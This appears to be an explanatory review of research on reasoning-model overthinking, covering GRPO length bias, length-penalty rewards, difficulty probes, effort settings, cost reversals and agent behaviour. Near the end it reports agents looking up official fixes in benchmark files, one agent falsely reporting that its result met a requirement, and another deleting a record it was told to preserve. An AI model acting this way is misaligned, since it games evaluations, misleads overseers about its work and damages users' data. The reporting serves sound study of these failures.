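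The bias could therefore help explain why wrong responses are so much longer than correct ones in many of the earlier experiments. It doesn't explain well why a model would give 13 solutions to "2 plus 3". On a question that a model nearly always gets right, the bias favors short answers, and if every response in the group is right, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The bias could cause long answers to easy questions only if habits learned on hard questions spread to easy ones.

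To test their account, Liu and colleagues removed the length factor and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With both versions, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong responses than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. The researchers found a similar difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

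This is good evidence that the algorithm causes some of the growth, but the experiment removed two terms at once. One of them, division by the standard deviation, gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one response in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half are correct, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much. The extra weight on questions the model almost never solves might itself encourage longer responses.

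PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, can have the same bias. Its formula has no length factor, but Liu and colleagues found one in all five open-source implementations they examined. Some projects that reproduced R1-Zero's growing responses used PPO, so their results do not show that responses grow without the bias.

There is little later evidence. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with the length bias corrected. Performance trends stayed the same, which suggests that the bias did not cause them, but the experiment did not test what makes responses grow. The responses of Lee and colleagues' model became shorter under standard GRPO. This fits the part of the theory about correct answers, since the model was already right most of the time. Arora and Zanette's training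 code came from one of the five projects with the bias, so the bias may have contributed to their result too.

### A flat charge on length

If models overthink because tokens cost them nothing, putting a price on tokens should shorten their responses, especially where the extra text is useless. Arora and Zanette tested this with the reward

reward = 1 − *α* *σ*((length − mean) / SD) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

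The mean and standard deviation (SD) are calculated over the correct responses to the same question. *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* is the maximum penalty. With *α* = 0.2, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.90. A correct response gets 0.85 if it is one SD longer than average and 0.95 if it is one SD shorter. Even the longest correct response gets at least 0.8, which is always more than a wrong response gets.

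Although *α* is the same for every question, the penalty for an extra token varies. Suppose correct answers to an easy question average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and correct answers to a hard one average 8,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. Adding 100 tokens to a correct response of average length lowers the reward by about 0.046 on the easy question and 0.0025 on the hard one. The formula therefore penalizes long reasoning less on hard questions, without anyone having to label them as hard.

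Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. With *α* = 0.1, the 7B model's responses on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. It used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K at similar accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. With *α* = 0.2, responses on AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy fell by 2 points, though the test's 30 problems are too few to measure such a small loss.

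The most informative comparison is with the same training at *α* = 0, because it isolates the effect of the length penalty. Setting *α* to 0.2 cut token use by a further 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME, whose problems are harder. Training on shortened responses and training with SAGE had reduced token use on easy and hard problems by roughly similar proportions. The larger reduction on easy problems, which need fewer tokens, supports the idea that models overthink partly because their training did not penalize length.

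The algorithm can interfere with the charge, however. Suppose every response to an easy question is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − *α* and 1. The mean is 1 − *α*/2 and the standard deviation is *α*/√12. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the shortest response has an advantage of

(*α*/2) / (*α*/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

whatever the value of *α*. A tiny charge then pushes the model toward short answers as hard as a large one. When Arora and Zanette added this division to their method, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it, so they left it out.

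### A charge that depends on difficulty

Wan and colleagues went a step further and made the charge depend on an estimate of each question's difficulty. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer every training question once and used the length *L* of its answer:

*z* = (√*L* − *μ*) / *s* + 0.1 if the answer was wrong, or + 0 if it was right

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of √*L* over the training set. The square root reduces the influence of a few very long answers. The difficulty *D* is *z*, raised to 0.2 if it is lower and cut to 1.8 if it is higher. During training, a response pays a charge of

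*λ* = min(0.5, length/9,000) × (*D* + 0.8).

A correct answer earns 1 − *λ*, a wrong one earns −0.2 − *λ*, and a response without a readable answer earns −1.

As printed, this formula penalizes each token more on difficult questions, the opposite of what one would expect. The penalty for a 900-token response is 0.10 on the easiest questions and 0.26 on the hardest. On the hardest questions, a correct answer of 4,500 tokens gets a reward of −0.30, lower than the −0.23 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Few questions are this difficult. Probably more than half have the minimum difficulty of 0.2, since *z* averages about zero and a minority of long answers pulls the average up.

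Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, called R1-Qwen3-8B in the table.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.6 → 94.3 | 1,097 → 363 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 87.8 → 92.2 | 3,187 → 1,355 | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 26.7 → 43.3 | 7,442 → 5,950 | 20% |
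| R1-Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.9 → 93.8 | 1,726 → 495 | 71% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 3,895 → 1,360 | 65% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 16.7 → 30.0 | 7,633 → 6,158 | 19% |

Savings were again largest on the easiest problems. On AIME, one model improved from 8 problems solved to 13 and the other from 5 to 9, but most of this improvement could come from finishing within the token limit. The tests stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens, and the untrained models averaged more than 7,400 on AIME, so many of their attempts must have ended without an answer.

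It is also unclear whether the difficulty estimate helped. Arora and Zanette's flat length penalty produced the same pattern of reductions in length without one. Wan and colleagues removed three parts of their estimate one at a time, and removing the extra 0.1 for wrong answers lengthened MATH-500 responses by 38%. But they did not compare the full method with a length penalty that ignores difficulty.

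### Reading difficulty from the model's internal state

A model might already detect how hard a question is without using that information to limit its effort. Hu and colleagues describe work in which reasoning models distinguish levels of complexity in their early layers. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses such information to control effort without retraining the model.

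They began by measuring uncertainty on mathematics problems from ten difficulty levels, as rated by GPT-4o, with 300 problems per level and ten responses to each. Their measure is entropy, averaged over all the tokens in a response:

*H*ₜ = −Σⱼ *p*ₜⱼ log *p*ₜⱼ

Here *p*ₜⱼ is the probability of the *j*-th possible token at position *t*. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. In three models, entropy was high on easy problems, 22% to 25% lower on problems of medium difficulty, and high again on hard ones. High entropy is expected on hard problems, but the models answered the easy ones accurately, so the researchers take the high entropy there as a sign of overthinking.

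A more benign explanation is that easy problems involve less calculation. Entropy here measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer. It is low during a calculation, which leaves little choice about what to write next, and higher once the model has found the answer and could equally well stop, rephrase or start a check. If much of the uncertainty comes from text after the answer, the pattern would fit both explanations.

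DiffAdapt works in three steps:

1. The researchers sample ten responses to each training question and label it "normal" if the model is usually right and has low entropy, "hard" if it is often wrong, and "easy" otherwise.
2. They train a probe, a small separate network, to predict this label from the model's internal state after it has read the question and before it has written anything.
3. For a new question, the probe's prediction selects a prompt, a degree of randomness and a token limit. "Normal" questions get the full limit, "easy" ones 40% of it, and "hard" ones 50%.

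For the R1-Distill models, a question counts as normal if the model answers it correctly at least 85% of the time with entropy of at most 0.35, and as hard if the model is right less than 60% of the time. A question that the model solves in seven of ten attempts meets neither condition, so it counts as easy.

Liu and colleagues deliberately set a low limit for hard questions. They expect the model to fail these whatever it writes, so they want it to "fail fast". This suits a limited budget, little of which should go to hopeless questions.

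They first tried an ideal version that runs all three strategies and keeps the shortest correct answer. With Qwen3-4B, it raised average accuracy by 7.2% over the best single strategy and used from 198 tokens on GSM8K to 4,675 on AIME 2025. Like the ideal stopping rule discussed earlier, it needs the answer key. It also gets three chances at each question, which helps its accuracy.

The real probe saved less. Compared with treating every question as normal, DiffAdapt reduced token use across eight benchmarks by 22.4% for Qwen3-4B and 9.7% for R1-Distill-7B, with comparable or better accuracy. It also saved 10.1% in ThinkPrune-7B, a model that had already learned to write less through reinforcement learning. (A test on 40 olympiad problems took 10 minutes instead of 64. This is far more than the token savings would suggest, perhaps because the system processes questions in batches and one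 very long response can hold up the rest.)

The probe's success shows that the internal state contains some usable information about difficulty before the trace begins, but not how good that information is, since the shorter limits and different prompts save tokens even when the prediction is wrong.

### When pressure for brevity goes too far

Rewarding short answers could cause models to underthink by putting in too little effort. Wan and colleagues saw signs of this when they prompted their trained models to be brief. With one prompt, which limited each step to a minimal draft, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on GSM8K but by 9.4 on MATH-500, where its responses shrank from 1,355 tokens to 566. R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.4% to 67.0%, although its responses were only a quarter shorter.

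Wan and colleagues conclude that their training left only the necessary steps. The losses suggest that little was left to cut, but the same prompt had slightly raised accuracy on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning still had plenty of redundant text.

Training may shorten responses by removing checks. The study does not count checks, but it reports where the correct answer first appears in a response. Multiplying the reported averages gives a rough estimate that, on MATH-500, training cut the text before Qwen3-4B's first correct answer from about 990 tokens to 700, and the text after it from about 2,200 to 660. Most of the reduction therefore came from the part where the model confirms its answer. Accuracy did not fall, so most of those confirmations were probably unnecessary, although having fewer responses cut off could have raised accuracy and hidden some harm.

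The clearest evidence of damage comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B with 11 reward designs under otherwise identical conditions. The table shows four of these designs after 1,200 training steps, except the correctness-only design, which is shown after 1,000. The fixed bonus rewards short answers only if they are correct, while the length penalty applies to all answers, correct or wrong.

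| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy (%) | OlympiadBench tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 | 5,553 | 55.3 | 9,579 | 30.0 |
| Correctness only | 88.8 | 4,091 | 56.2 | 7,982 | 33.3 |
| Fixed bonus | 84.4 | 2,255 | 33.2 | 4,767 | 10.0 |
| Charge on all answers | 68.0 | 561 | 32.5 | 1,222 | 0.0 |
| ACOER | 88.4 | 2,134 | 55.3 | 5,177 | 36.7 |

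When the length penalty applied to all answers, responses eventually became too short for the model to reason in, which the researchers call a collapse. This happened late enough in training that a team stopping at step 400 would have reported a success. At that point, the model scored 86.8% on MATH-500 and 54.2% on OlympiadBench, using 41% and 25% fewer tokens, respectively, than before training.

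The harm from the fixed bonus was harder to see. Lee and colleagues count this run as stable because it lost only 4.4 points on MATH-500, but it lost 22 points on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 harder problems. Testing only on a benchmark that is fairly easy for the model can therefore miss a serious loss on difficult questions.

Lee and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on charging wrong answers for their length. Suppose a model writes two wrong answers to a question, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,010. The only difference in reward is the tiny charge for ten tokens, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1. On a question the model cannot solve, all it learns is to write less. (The researchers claim that the advantage can grow without limit, but in their own example it is always exactly 1. The harm comes from treating a trivial difference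 as a large one.)

All eight methods with a continuous penalty of this kind collapsed, compared with one of the six others. The test meant to isolate the cause is less convincing. The researchers added a term for wrong answers to the fixed bonus at three different weights, and all three runs collapsed, even the one with a weight of 0.01. But one of the two runs without the term also collapsed, and it did so earlier than some of the runs with it. Also, the formula as printed deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which does not fit the explanation.

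The theory may still apply to Wan and colleagues' method, which penalizes length in wrong answers as well as right ones. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 94.5% at step 20, was about 91.8% at step 60, and dropped sharply right after that. Wan and colleagues chose to end training at step 60 after seeing this curve, so they used MATH-500 both to select the stopping point and to report results.

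Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, and judges their length against the running average length of recent correct answers. It raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar safeguards that other researchers had tried by mid-2025, including a cap on the bonus to prevent an early "length collapse".

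ACOER shortened responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems by 79% and to the hardest by 53%. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of only five problems out of 134. On a separate set of 1,324 hard problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. These results show no clear sign of underthinking, but they come from a single small model.

The models trained with ACOER and with the fixed bonus also produced responses of similar length. On OlympiadBench, the ACOER model used only 9% more tokens than the fixed-bonus model but scored 22 points higher. The small difference in length is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The fixed bonus seems to have damaged the reasoning itself or led the model to cut tokens it needed.

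Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA reach a similar conclusion in *DLER*. They use the simplest length penalty, cutting off responses at a limit, and attribute losses in accuracy to poor optimization rather than to the penalty's simplicity. Their training shortened responses by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. Among other changes, they normalized rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of within each question. This should reduce the problem Arora and Zanette found, where a tiny difference in length counts as much as a large one.

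## Effort settings and agents: what misallocated effort costs in use

Training determines how long a model tends to reason, but most commercial reasoning models now also have an effort setting that lets users adjust this without changing the model's parameters. Providers usually charge the same rate for the reasoning trace as for the visible answer, so users pay for any wasted reasoning.

### What an effort setting controls

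OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have six effort levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has similar levels but combines them with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how much to reason, guided by the level. Google's Gemini 2.5 takes a thinking budget instead, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) summarizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance to developers on effort settings. A higher setting makes the model compute more before it answers. In agents, which repeatedly issue a command, read the result and choose the next one, Anthropic's setting also affects how much the model plans and how many tools it calls.

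The names of effort levels do not correspond to a stated number of tokens, and developers do not share a common scale. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "high" is the lowest level with any reasoning. Developers also implement the levels differently. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning trace. The developers of Kimi K3 penalized the model in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. None of these methods guarantees that a model will solve every task at a high level that it can solve at a low one.

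Users also get little feedback on their choice of effort setting. Sun and colleagues compare effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer cannot tell even afterwards how much of the service was necessary. A user who gets a correct answer at high effort cannot tell whether low effort would also have produced it.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

The researchers ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels to find out how a different level would have changed the results. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, require a single response per question. The other two are for agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the study used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing real bugs in software projects.

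Higher effort usually raised the total score, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models tested, improved from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. On GPQA, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had missed at low effort, but missed 5 that it had solved. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest tested effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model on that test, lost eight tasks and gained five between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

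Chance alone could produce losses of this size, because each agent attempted each task only once per effort level. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks at every effort level, and always or never solves the other 59. Comparing one run at each of two levels would then show, on average, 7.5 tasks lost and 7.5 gained (30 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Sun and colleagues check this with published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each effort level. They count a task as solved if any of the four runs succeeds, so a model loses a task only if all four runs at the higher level fail. Each of the five models still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort rose from high to xhigh.

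This criterion is stricter but does not remove the problem. If a model solves a task in 16% of attempts at both effort levels, it has about a 50% chance of at least one success in four runs, and so a 25% chance of appearing to lose the task. The researchers acknowledge that the losses occur at rates comparable to chance and call them "observed reversals", not a decline in ability. The results show that a user who chooses more effort may get a worse outcome on a given run, but not that the extra effort caused it.

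### Gains that came from finding the answer

SWE-Bench Pro had a flaw that made higher effort look more useful than it was. The project files included a history of later changes, which often contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. The researchers removed the history, restricted network access and ran the tasks again. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning level with the highest one tested.

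| Model | Original tasks solved (%), lowest → highest | Corrected tasks solved (%), lowest → highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 → 79.5 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 → 70.5 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 → 65.9 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 → 93.2 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
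| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

On the corrected tasks, the average gain from higher effort fell from about 26 percentage points to 8, and it shrank for every model. With 44 tasks and one run each, the individual figures are rough, but the pattern suggests that much of the original gain came from looking up the answer. Three models still gained at least 16 points, so low effort was not enough for some problems.

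### Paying more for tasks that low effort solves

The extra cost of high effort is easier to establish than the lost tasks. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of each effort level on tasks that a model solved at every level. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, although higher effort could not improve the outcome on these tasks. A model that adjusted well to difficulty would cost about the same at each level. On Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 from low to xhigh effort.

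For an agent, much of the extra cost comes from reading rather than reasoning. At each step, the model processes the whole history again, including its earlier commands and their results. If every step adds *a* tokens to the history, then over *n* steps the model reads about

0 + *a* + 2*a* + … + (*n* − 1)*a* = *a* *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of history. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 steps at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and its charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or about 3.5 times. Its total cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

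Turning reasoning off can be expensive for the same reason. GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 steps at low effort but 21.5 with no reasoning, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A little planning apparently saved the model many steps of trial and error.

The time a user spends waiting for an agent can cost more than the tokens. When the researchers valued that time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the cost of GPT-5.6-sol's xhigh runs rose from $1.24 to $4.62 per task. The higher figure assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it is probably too high for many people.

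### Choosing a level for each task

If no single effort level suits every task, it might be better to choose one for each task. The researchers first had the models read each task and predict the lowest level that would be enough. Using these predictions had no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random.

A simpler rule, called naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning level and retries at the highest only if an external check finds that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest level, it cut costs by a median across models of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it cost less for four models and more for the other four.

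The rule saves money when low effort is both cheap and often successful. If an attempt costs *c*ₗ at low effort and *c*ₕ at high effort, and low effort succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost is *c*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ. This is less than *c*ₕ only if

*c*ₗ < *p* *c*ₕ.

If low effort succeeds on half of the tasks and the failures are rerun at high effort, trying low effort first saves money only if it costs less than half as much as high effort. In practice it may have to cost even less, because the tasks that fail at low effort are likely to be the ones that cost most at high effort.

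Sun and colleagues report that laddering matched or beat the highest effort level for every model and benchmark, but their method guarantees this result. They reconstructed the policy from recorded runs and counted a task as solved if either the low or the high run solved it, so laddering could not score lower than the high run alone. They also made a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE runs, allowing every policy a second attempt after a failure. "Top" means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where the two levels are high and max.

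| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two attempts at top effort solved the most tasks for every model, so the reason to use laddering, which starts at low effort and raises it on the retry, is to save money. When GPT-5.6-sol starts at low effort, retrying at top effort instead of low solves an additional 17.2% of tasks for an extra $2.11 per task, or about $12 per additional success. Making the first attempt at top effort too solves only another 3.1%, at about $73 per additional success. For GPT-5.6-luna, which hardly ever succeeds at low effort,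 making the first attempt at top effort costs less than $1 per additional success, so starting low makes little sense.

The study's upper limit is an ideal selector that is given every result in advance and picks the cheapest level that succeeded. Both practical rules fall short of it, and Sun and colleagues conclude that choosing the right level remains an open problem. But part of the gap exists because the selector's score, like that of the ideal stopping rule discussed earlier, includes lucky successes that no practical rule could have predicted. Laddering also requires an external check, which many users do not have.

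### When the cheaper model costs more

Wasted effort also distorts comparisons between models, because providers advertise a price per token and not per task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on nine benchmarks, using the sum of the input and output prices as the listed price. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered an AIME question about a lottery:

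| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14.00 | $3.00 |
| Tokens in the trace | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the trace | $0.0065 | $0.0352 |
| Cost of the visible answer | $0.0079 | $0.0018 |
| Total, without the question | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

The other model's output price is 4.7 times Gemini's, but Gemini wrote twelve times as many tokens and so cost about 2.6 times as much. A model with a lower price per token costs more overall whenever the ratio of its token count to the other model's exceeds the ratio of their prices. Gemini would have been much cheaper if the reasoning traces were free.

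In the March 2026 version of the study, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. A May revision added agent tasks, for a total of 12 benchmarks, and reported a share of 32%. In that version, Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more to run across all the tasks. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* also reports that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones and sometimes cost more per question despite lower token prices.

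The March figure depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was cheap for its listed price because it was the only one of the eight models that ran without reasoning. In the study's cost table, Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Among the other seven models, 30 of 189 comparisons are reversals, or 16%. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash has a lower listed price than Haiku but cost 28 times as much on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Users do pay these higher costs, but some of the reversals compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't. The totals also leave out accuracy, so a model can look like a bargain even if its answers are wrong.

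To measure how much the traces contribute, Chen, Zhang and colleagues recalculated every cost in the March version with the trace tokens counted as free. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8, or 70%. For the larger set of tasks in the revision, they identify the number of steps an agent takes as another main cause. Some models took ten times as many steps as others on the same task.

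Even a user who knows a model's average cost cannot predict the cost of a single question well. The researchers ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. The longest trace for a problem had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case, from GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 3 Flash varied least, with a ratio of at most 2. An apparent difference in effort between two questions may therefore be partly due to variation between runs.

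### Reasoning in place of acting

Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can collect more evidence. Suppose a program fails because of either a wrong file path or a missing library, and the error message fits both. The cause depends on what is on the computer, so listing the files might identify it in one short step, while more reasoning will not. An agent can therefore often run a test instead of reasoning for another thousand tokens, and a long trace can be wasteful even when every step in it is sound.

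In *The Danger of Overthinking* (February 2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues published the first systematic study of this choice. They use "overthinking" in a special sense, to mean relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback. They had 19 models attempt SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and found three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps elaborating its plans but does little. In "rogue actions", it responds to an error by issuing several commands at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task without checking its conclusion that its fix will work or that the problem cannot be solved. This last pattern is closer to the kind of underthinking caused by too little effort, at least where another test would have exposed the mistake.

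Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the record of each run from 0 to 10, where 10 meant complete detachment from feedback, without being told whether the fix had worked. Its scores on 20 runs correlated strongly with those of four human experts.

Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for conventional models. The first average is 1.6 times the second, although the paper describes it as nearly three times higher. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. This does not show that overthinking caused the failures, because an agent that keeps running into errors may fall back on planning or give up. Rogue actions also tend to follow setbacks, according to the paper.

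More reasoning does not always raise the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so the version with more reasoning tokens was slightly less detached from feedback. How a model issues commands also had a large effect. When o1 used its built-in tool-calling format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning may have been difficulty with the text format. Cuadron and colleagues doubt the format explains the whole improvement, since it raised o1's result on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

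The most practical result uses the score to choose between runs:

| Method with o1 | Problems solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0 | $400 |
| Two runs at low effort, keeping the lower score | 27.3 | $800 |
| Three runs at low effort, keeping the lowest score | 30.3 | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1 | $1,400 |

Choosing between low-effort runs at random would leave the success rate at about 21%, so the score helps predict which runs succeed. Unlike laddering, the method needs no external check. The savings are somewhat overstated because the costs exclude the judge model, which had to read every run.

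Those agents are now old. Sun and colleagues did not use the same score, but their records from 2026 models do not fit the idea that agents reason instead of acting. At a higher effort setting, GPT-5.6-sol took nearly twice as many steps on SWE-Bench Pro. On the DeepSWE tasks, reasoning tokens accounted for at most 15% of the cost in the models that reported them, while input tokens accounted for 69% to 91%.

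Much of the additional activity was checking. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models verified their work more often at the highest effort level than at the lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. These checks resemble the repeated confirmations in arithmetic traces, but each one also adds to the history that the model has to reread.

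An agent's checks can also test the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort level reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the official test, while the low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a project. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. At lower effort it left that record alone and passed.
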